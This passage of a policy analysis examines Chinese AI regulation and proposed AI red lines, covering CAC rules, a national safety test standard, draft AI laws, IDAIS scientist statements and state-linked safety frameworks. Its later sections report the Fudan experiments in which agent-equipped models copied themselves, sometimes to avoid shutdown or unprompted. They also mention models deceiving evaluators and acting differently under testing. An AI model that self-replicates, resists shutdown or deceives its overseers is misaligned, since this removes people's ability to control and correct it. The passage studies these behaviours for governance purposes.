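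The CAC narrowed the measures before issuing them. A comparison by the law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the April 2023 draft referred to both developing and using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. The final scope clause refers only to use. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it only for its own researchers therefore falls outside the measures.

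The CAC enforces the rules for public services partly through filing (备案), a registration process. Providers must complete it through their local cyberspace authority if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In January and February 2026, 48 new services completed filing and 46 applications completed a related registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The CAC also runs campaigns against services already on the market. The July 2026 newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, reports that the first phase of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items.

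Content cases can extend well beyond political speech. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would, on request, draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) treats the case as serious damage to the military's image and discusses whether developers can still defend themselves by claiming that their technology is neutral.

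The same article, from October 2026, cites the 2023 version of the Interim Measures and mentions no amendment. It quotes a lawyer, Zeng Lin, as saying that the Measures are departmental rules, so a court can use them to judge how much care a provider owed, but not as the direct basis for deciding who infringed a copyright.

### A weak statute and a strict rule

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature's standing committee added on 28 October 2025, is the highest-ranking text on AI and one of the least demanding. It commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. It does not use the terms "red line" or "bottom line".

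Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) finds that Article 20 creates no binding obligations for developers and notes that it sits in a chapter on "support and promotion". Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more positive in an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), calling it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Article 20 could support later regulations, but developers cannot violate it because it is a promise by the state about its own work. In the same interview, Zhi calls for "bottom-line thinking" and for using existing laws to "hold the safety bottom line" (守牢安全底线).

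The rules on AI companions rank lower but set a much firmer limit. The CAC and four other bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They ban providers from offering virtual companions or romantic partners to minors (CGTN, 2026). The ban is clear to providers and does not depend on a risk assessment. The Hunan Provincial Government's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) adds that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour.

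It is not always clear which services count as companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final version requires the emotional interaction to be continuous, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A customer-service bot that expresses sympathy once about a lost parcel would probably fall outside the rules, while a tutoring program that acts as a child's friend over a school year might be covered.

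Article 3 of the draft calls for preventing "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控). Loss of control here presumably refers to a service's uncontrolled effects on its users rather than to an AI system evading shutdown. The draft's opening articles contain neither "red line" nor "bottom line".

Journalists used both terms prominently when explaining the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026. The state broadcaster's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) asked what legal "red lines" and bottom lines the court had drawn. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University answered that people need authorisation to create a digital version of someone's face or voice. Shen also said that the court exempted open-source developers from liability to encourage innovation. A commentary from People's Daily Online, *最高法意见划出边界* (2026), praised the opinion for strictly holding the "legal red line"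 (法律红线). The red line here is a rule of civil liability, which an injured person enforces by suing.

### Testing a chatbot under the national standard

The most detailed limits are in a national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard is meant to support filing and official testing, so a provider that ignores it has little chance of entering the market.

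CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), refers in its introduction to an urgent need for "safety baselines". The translation does not show whether the Chinese term is *dixian* or *jixian* (基线), the ordinary technical word for a baseline.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions that are designed to draw out unsafe answers and cover every risk, and updates it monthly.

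| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

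The minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The must-answer questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Its staff draw 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and find 60 unsafe answers. That is a pass rate of 94%, above the 90% minimum that the standard sets for both this manual check and a separate automated one. The staff then draw 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%), which is above the 95% minimum. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer (7%), which exceeds the 5% limit.

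The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because it must meet every requirement. For it to pass, the company has to relax its filters without letting through too many unsafe answers.

The standard's only consequence for failure is a finding of "non-compliant". The practical penalty comes from the filing system. A model must meet the CAC's standards and complete filing before it can legally launch, Alex Colville writes for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. If a service is already running, regulators can use the Interim Measures to order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend it. The company does not have to delete the model or stop using it internally.

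Under the Interim Measures, even a single answer inciting separatism is illegal, but a service can give 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 and still pass the test. It could even pass while failing every question about separatism. In banks of the minimum size, those questions could make up only 2.5% of the main bank (50 questions) and 4% of the must-refuse bank (20 questions), both within the permitted margins. Officials would be unlikely to approve such a service, but the test alone would usually not stop it. The 90% pass rate is therefore a bottom line for the service as a whole, and the red line is still the ban in the Interim Measures.

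| Question | Interim Measures: prohibited content | National standard: model output tests | Companion rules: minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | Generating the listed kinds of content | Giving too many unsafe answers, or refusing too many or too few questions | Offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners |
| Is the ban absolute? | Yes, though several categories are vague | No; up to 10% of sampled answers may be unsafe | Yes |
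| Whom does it bind? | Providers and users of public services | Providers, in practice through filing | Providers |
| Who checks? | The CAC and other departments | Providers, outside evaluators and the authorities that handle filing | The CAC, with other departments |
| What follows a breach? | Orders to correct, suspension, or penalties under other laws | A finding of "non-compliant", which can block filing | Liability for the provider |

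The answers to the last two questions are much fuller here than for the diplomatic texts or the non-binding Frameworks. China can evidently write enforceable limits on AI when it wants to. However, CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Political control and frontier risks

Colville argues that Chinese "AI safety" puts the regime's political security first. He was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers that China shares their concerns, based partly on a voluntary safety pledge by Chinese companies. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories also contributed to the standard, which he thinks shows what they mean by safety.

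Colville's best evidence is a set of sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped to write. In them, advocacy of human rights is treated as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and only gave assurances about the government's work. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

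The standard supports part of this criticism. "Socialist core values" come first in the list, and the provider's keyword filter must contain at least 200 terms for each risk in that group, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. The must-answer questions may make the problem worse, because a model that cannot refuse questions about China's political system must give answers the tester will accept.

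Only three of the 31 risks, though, are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The table of minimums gives discrimination more questions than the whole "core values" group. CSET's translator chose "safety" for *anquan* (安全) because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. The sample questions weaken the argument that the standard is mostly not political, since they show how a tester can give a political meaning to an ordinary category such as terrorism. Colville is right about the order of priorities, but the standard also protects privacy, copyright and people who face discrimination.

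Those who see convergence can reply that regulators could use the same mechanisms for frontier risks. Concordia AI cautiously makes this argument about the guidelines for AI emergencies that TC260 issued on 22 September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and call on companies to report significant ones to regulators. Their examples of harmful content include sharing techniques for hacking and cyberattacks, a recognised frontier risk. But Concordia AI found no reference to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control, and the example for the most serious level is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security.

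The national standard supports the reply even less. Its list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, deception of evaluators or self-replication. A recipe for nerve gas would probably count as endangering "the physical or mental health of another", but a provider could write its 20 questions on that risk without mentioning weapons. A bank of questions also cannot show whether a model will copy itself to another computer, because testers have to give the model tools and watch what it does to find out.

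Regulators have started to address AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In May 2026, the CAC and two other departments issued policy opinions on AI agents. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) contains an official explanation of them. Such opinions direct the work of officials but carry no penalties of their own. The reply is therefore right about what the regulatory system could do, but the binding rules still deal mostly with content and harm to individual users.

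### The draft AI laws

China does not have a general AI law, though one could close this gap. Scholars have written several drafts, none with legal force. The best known is a model law from a project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

The model law mainly relies on a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Others would only need to be filed. Developing a listed product without a permit would be illegal, so the list could work like a red line for unlicensed developers, but it would not ban the product itself because the authority could grant a permit. A separate scholars' draft from 2024 relies on extra duties for "critical AI", including large foundation models, and also regulates dangerous systems more than it prohibits them.

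Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the work on these two drafts, later wrote an article for *Science* with other academic and industry experts. According to Concordia AI, they praise Chinese regulation for exempting scientific research and open-source releases, but suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of "extreme risks" from misuse. This would be a significant change, since a frontier model can be dangerous before its developer offers it to the public.

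Other scholars want a bottom line to restrain regulators. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) recommends a clear "safety bottom line" (安全底线) to keep "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), the habit of treating everything as a security problem, from harming industry. Companies would know they were free to innovate above the line. The newest draft, which Zhejiang University published in October 2026, is also meant to reduce the burden on business. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (Yi and Shan, 2026) reports that the draft responds to complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, while protecting users' rights.

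The official timetable for comprehensive AI legislation is still open. In May 2026, the State Council's legislative plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarizes this in English as "comprehensive AI legislation", omitting "healthy development", which signals support for the industry. The legislature's standing committee had a less definite plan, published the same day as the State Council's. It told the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, with a review "depending on circumstances" (视情安排审议).

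On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Qin (2026) reported this in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Senior prosecutor Liu Taizong said in Wuzhen the next day that prosecutors would help advance one, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).

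The standing committee ended its session on 6 November by ratifying the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws the committee adopted, which dealt with cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. A year after Li promised precise legal red lines, the government had not published a draft AI law that would show where they are.

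## Red lines endorsed by scientists with government ties

Chinese scientists have been far more specific about red lines than Chinese officials. In March 2024, thirteen people from China's universities, research institutes and companies joined Western colleagues in proposing five red lines for AI. Some of the thirteen hold government advisory posts, and three now help lead the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Their signatures show which limits well-connected people in China were willing to endorse in public, though they do not commit the state. State-backed institutions have since reused some of the proposal's wording.

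### The five red lines of March 2024

The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second IDAIS meeting. They published their list of red lines as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), called it non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. A condition narrows each red line.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Limiting condition | What falls outside |
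|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability | "Without explicit human approval and assistance" | Copying that a person approves and helps with |
| Power seeking | Take actions that increase its power and influence | "Unduly" | Gains in influence that people consider proper |
| Assisting weapon development | Increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" | Help that adds little to what a person could already find |
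| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks | "Autonomously", and with serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An attack that a human hacker directs |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators | "Consistently", and only about the other four red lines | Lying to a user about anything else |

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are about what a system is *able* to do. A model could therefore cross the cyberattack line without attacking anyone, and a regulator would not have to wait for damage before acting. But ability depends on circumstances. A model that cannot break into a bank from an isolated computer might be able to if it had internet access and a stolen password. The signatories do not specify which settings a tester should use.

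The phrase "approval and assistance," read literally, requires both human approval and human assistance. If an engineer approves an overnight run in which a model trains its own successor, but nobody assists, the model has crossed the line. As AI systems take over more research work, this condition could rule out a good deal of ordinary laboratory practice.

To apply "substantially" in the weapons line, a tester would have to measure how much better people do at a relevant task with the model than with, say, a search engine, and someone would have to decide how large a difference is too large. The power-seeking line is the vaguest, because "unduly" depends on a judgement about how much influence an AI system ought to have.

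The other four red lines depend on the one against deception, because a clean test result means very little if a model can persistently hide, for example, its skill at cyberattacks. Two and a half years later, TC260's Framework 3.0 described models that behave differently when they are being tested.

### Registration, audits and market access

To enforce the list, the signatories proposed that governments immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see the most advanced systems within their borders and give them ways to stop a dangerous model from spreading or operating. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met them. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

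Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is a demanding standard, because tests give stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

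This is a much fuller answer to who checks compliance and what follows a breach than most expert statements give, but it has gaps. The scientists gave no figure for the registration thresholds and did not say who would carry out the audit. The market penalty would fall on a whole country, including its careful companies, and would have little effect on a system that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own use.

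On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI. A press report repeated in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". Both descriptions come from outside the government. FAR.AI's head was a signatory, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting does not commit an official to anything.

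### From Oxford to London

At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled AI development, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports. They recommended that governments define red lines that, once crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. The Beijing statement later listed specific red lines but did not repeat the shutdown rule.

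That rule would be impossible to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and a later signatory, saw openness mainly as an advantage. She argued in February 2025 that open-source models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the same statements and warned of catastrophic risks from releasing increasingly powerful models.

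IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer would do only limited testing below the threshold but would have to submit a safety case above it. The safety case is a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the design is safe, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before any more training or deployment. The signatories also said that scientists needed further consensus on what the red lines should be.

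The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, changed what a red line applies to. IDAIS's summary describes the new proposal as "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that summer's Shanghai AI conference, calls them "behavioral" red lines. The signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

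A red line that prohibits a behaviour is easier for developers to comply with than one that prohibits a capability. Under the Shanghai approach, a developer could keep a model that is capable of copying itself, as long as the model never does so. But a behavioural red line may give no warning, since the first clear breach could be an actual escape.

The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, no longer used the term. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation, and neither version contains "red line" or "bottom line". The signatories warned that within a year, individuals and groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They asked governments and developers to agree on "frontier cyber capability thresholds" (前沿网络能力阈值).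 A model that reached a threshold would undergo testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

The new word fits a different remedy. A red line is meant to be permanent, while the signatories noted that such delays are "not necessarily permanent", because they give defenders time to repair weaknesses. The subject had also narrowed to misuse in cyberattacks and biology, with loss of control mentioned near the end as a future danger. The absence of the term "red line" therefore doesn't show that the scientists had abandoned the Beijing list.

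The London translation has one error, in the figures for what is at stake. The English gives "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese gives hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命).

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The launch release named Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, among the signatories. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the appeal in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The appeal now has more than 300 prominent supporters, according to its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

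Signing the Global Call commits a scientist to less than signing the Beijing statement does. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances" but do not endorse particular ones. Their website gives examples, including bans on mass surveillance, social scoring and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The organisers warn that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views, so a signature does not show that Yao or any other Chinese signatory supports a ban on mass surveillance.

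One example covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The organisers describe this as a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but they left out the Beijing condition about human assistance. Under their wording, an engineer could approve an overnight run of such a system and go home without crossing the red line.

The website also lists Premier Li Qiang among leaders who have voiced support for "binding international guardrails". In published accounts of his speeches in Davos and Shanghai, he does not propose a treaty or any other binding instrument.

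Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted. The organisers report six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere started a related project in Beijing in January 2026. *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) describes the project as seeking consensus on "guardrails", a looser term than "red lines".

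### Who signed, and what ties they have

The table lists signatories from Chinese institutions, based on the lists published by IDAIS and the Global Call. The names for London come from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Statement | Best-known Chinese signatories | Others from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Zhang HongJiang |
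| Beijing, March 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
| Venice, September 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Gao Qiqi, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Brian Tse, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |
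| Global Call, from September 2025 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan | Organisations: Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Z.ai, Shanghai AI Research Institute |
| London, April 2026 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | None named in Tsinghua's report |

Yao is the only one of the five best-known figures whose signature is confirmed on all six documents. Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting but is not on its list of signatories. Zeng Yi is not on the Shanghai list, although he backed the Global Call two months later.

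The scientists' ties to the state vary widely. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes most of these ties in its account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. MIRI names Yao, Xue and Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders.

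| Signatory | Post at a university or institute | Public or advisory role | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two computing and AI schools at Tsinghua, a state university; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | No public office listed; Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter | Among its leaders |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of an AI governance institute, both at Tsinghua | External adviser to the State Council; chaired an advisory body of the science ministry | Among its leaders |
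| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of a national AI governance committee; served on a UN advisory body | Among its leaders |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor and founding dean of Tsinghua's AI industry institute; former president of Baidu | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | No role reported |
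| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's centre for international security | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Announced its launch, but is not on its website |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry | CAICT is a member |

Of the scientists' government ties, Xue's has the clearest record of influence. He chaired the committee whose 2021 call for permanent human control reappeared in Xi's Initiative. An adviser's sentence can thus become China's diplomatic position, though Xue's committee may not have been solely responsible for this one.

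Zeng has written most directly about red lines as a tool. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for clear red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations behind it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests that Zeng helped to develop, also lists him at a Beijing key laboratory for safe AI.

Of these signatories, Wei and his colleague Hu Naying worked closest to a ministry at the time. In July 2025, they endorsed the statement that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine human control. Four months later, their employer, CAICT, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report. The two views are compatible, but the example shows how poorly two employees' signatures predict their institution's priorities.

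No serving official of a Chinese ministry or regulator appears on the four published IDAIS lists. Singapore allowed an assistant chief executive of its infocommunications authority to sign in Venice. Chinese officials have met the scientists without signing. Before the 2025 Shanghai conference, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo, met Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to Concordia AI, he told them that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", the usual official phrase.

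Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is not on any published list of IDAIS signatories, but he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the Shanghai conference in July, he warned that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". That is close to the concern behind the Beijing red line on self-improvement.

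### What CnAISDA is, and whom it speaks for

CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025 and found no sign of separate staff, research teams or budget. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year, has over 100 full-time staff, and tests frontier models itself.

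The body's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and uses "research network" instead of "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad and development at home.

Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, publicly confirmed this in July, the first official to do so. This support does not show who approves CnAISDA's texts, and the government has not stated that CnAISDA speaks in its name. Its documents are best treated as positions that Beijing is willing to have presented abroad, with more authority than a professor's opinion but less than a foreign-ministry document.

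The text that CnAISDA presented in Paris calls on scientists and governments to build further scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" (风险和红线), almost exactly what the Venice signatories had requested five months earlier. Another passage, on knowing about the most advanced systems and being able to curb the "operation of dangerous models", follows the registration proposal in the Beijing statement. The close overlap suggests that the drafters, some of whom probably belonged to both groups, worked from the IDAIS texts.

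They repeated the request for agreement but not the red lines, and the Paris text doesn't list any forbidden acts. Its English version is firmer than the Chinese on warnings. The English proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese only proposes to give early warning of them (进行预警).

When CnAISDA's members addressed companies in July 2025, they dropped the term "red line". CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which CAICT led, has seven voluntary commitments. Under the first, a company sets its own "risk baselines" (安全风险基线), which should fit its practical needs. The Chinese text uses the technical term *jixian* (基线) for "baseline" and contains neither "bottom line" nor "red line".

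A baseline that each company chooses for itself is a weak limit. One developer could set its baseline at withholding any model that gives useful advice on making nerve agents, another could only log such answers, and both would have kept the commitment. In more concrete provisions, companies agree to appoint someone responsible for safety, attack their own models in tests before release, and publish the models' limitations.

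In the sixth commitment, on frontier risks, the companies promise to strengthen their assessment of misuse and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". The text does not define that term, though at the launch CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI counted five new company signatories beyond the 17 that had signed an earlier version in December 2024, and found the published accounts of their safety practices "relatively generic".

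As with several government texts, the English version is aimed more at foreigners than the Chinese version is. The Chinese version says self-discipline is essential for gaining society's trust (社会信任), while the English version refers to "the trust of the international community".

### The World Internet Conference expert report

Zeng also co-led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had signed the Shanghai statement, and about 40 experts contributed. The report was published in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, where Vice-Minister Li Mingzheng promised legal red lines. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the conference.

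According to Concordia AI, the experts proposed that countries build consensus on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development" and jointly restrict AI use in sensitive areas of missile technology and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also proposed shared testing tools and international emergency procedures, which could include suspending dangerous experiments and stopping a model's deployment.

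A joint restriction on weapons uses would be much like the third Beijing red line, and the power to suspend an experiment would add a consequence, which most expert texts lack. In Concordia AI's summary, the experts do not specify who could order a suspension. They want the process to run through the United Nations because only a few countries take part in current cross-border testing.

Concordia AI thinks the report could shape the CAC's views. But the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not discuss AI safety. Concordia AI concludes from this that experts, not yet political leaders, are driving the subject there.

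### Yellow and red lines at the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went furthest in turning red lines into a testing procedure. In July 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, presented an "AI-45° law", which holds that safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), published that December, proposes a "yellow line" as an early warning before the red one. Its description of testing below and above the yellow line closely follows the Venice statement, which two laboratory researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed.

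In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI released a full risk-management framework for developers. It covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Unlike the Beijing list, it includes persuasion and collusion but has no separate area for power seeking.

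The yellow and red lines create three zones. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine measures. As a model approaches the yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), crossing the red line "can trigger restrictions" on further development or public release, wording that leaves the decision with the developer.

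One red line in the same paper is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers are to test for it with two sets of questions: WMDP-Bio, which measures what a model knows about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which measures how well it handles laboratory problems. A high score is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't establish that a novice with the model could grow a pathogen.

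The table applies the five questions to this red line, the Beijing line on replication and the CnAISDA baselines.

| Question | IDAIS Beijing: self-replication | Shanghai framework: biological agents | CnAISDA commitments: risk baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | Having a system that can copy itself | Having a model that makes harmful agents easier to get and spread | Setting a baseline |
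| Is the ban absolute? | Yes, unless a person approves and assists | The risk is "unacceptable", but restrictions are optional | There is no ban |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody until governments adopt it | Developers that choose to use the framework | Companies that sign, voluntarily |
| Who checks? | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules | The developer | The company; CAICT plans to use disclosure and testing |
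| What follows a breach? | Loss of market access for countries with inadequate rules | Possible limits on development or release | Nothing stated |

The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. None reached even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds. The results date from mid-2025, several generations of models ago, so they are weak evidence about the systems now in use.

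### The Fudan self-replication experiments

Seven months before the laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, a team at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, announced that two systems had crossed the one on self-replication. Pan Xudong, an associate professor there who later signed the Shanghai statement, led the work. The systems ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, neither of which was among the most capable models of the time.

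The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. They then told it to replicate itself and left it to work without help. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a live, separate copy of the system. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten. In further scenarios, a system had to copy itself before it was shut down, or instruct its copy to make another copy, starting a chain.

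In March 2025, the team reported a larger test in which 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. Some of these used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

Critics can object that the models copied themselves on request, which shows that they can replicate but not that they would try to escape. This objection is weak against the Beijing red line, because the signatories ruled out the *ability* to replicate without human approval and assistance, and no one helped the models. It is much stronger against the behavioural red lines of the 2025 Shanghai statement. Pan's team partly answered it by reporting some cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so.

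The easy conditions are a more serious problem. The models were open-weight, and the researchers provided a computer where a system could access its own files. An escaping system would usually have to steal its weights from a protected server, pay for other computers and keep running after people noticed it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks the task into such stages. In its tests in the third quarter of 2025, the five best-performing models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try.

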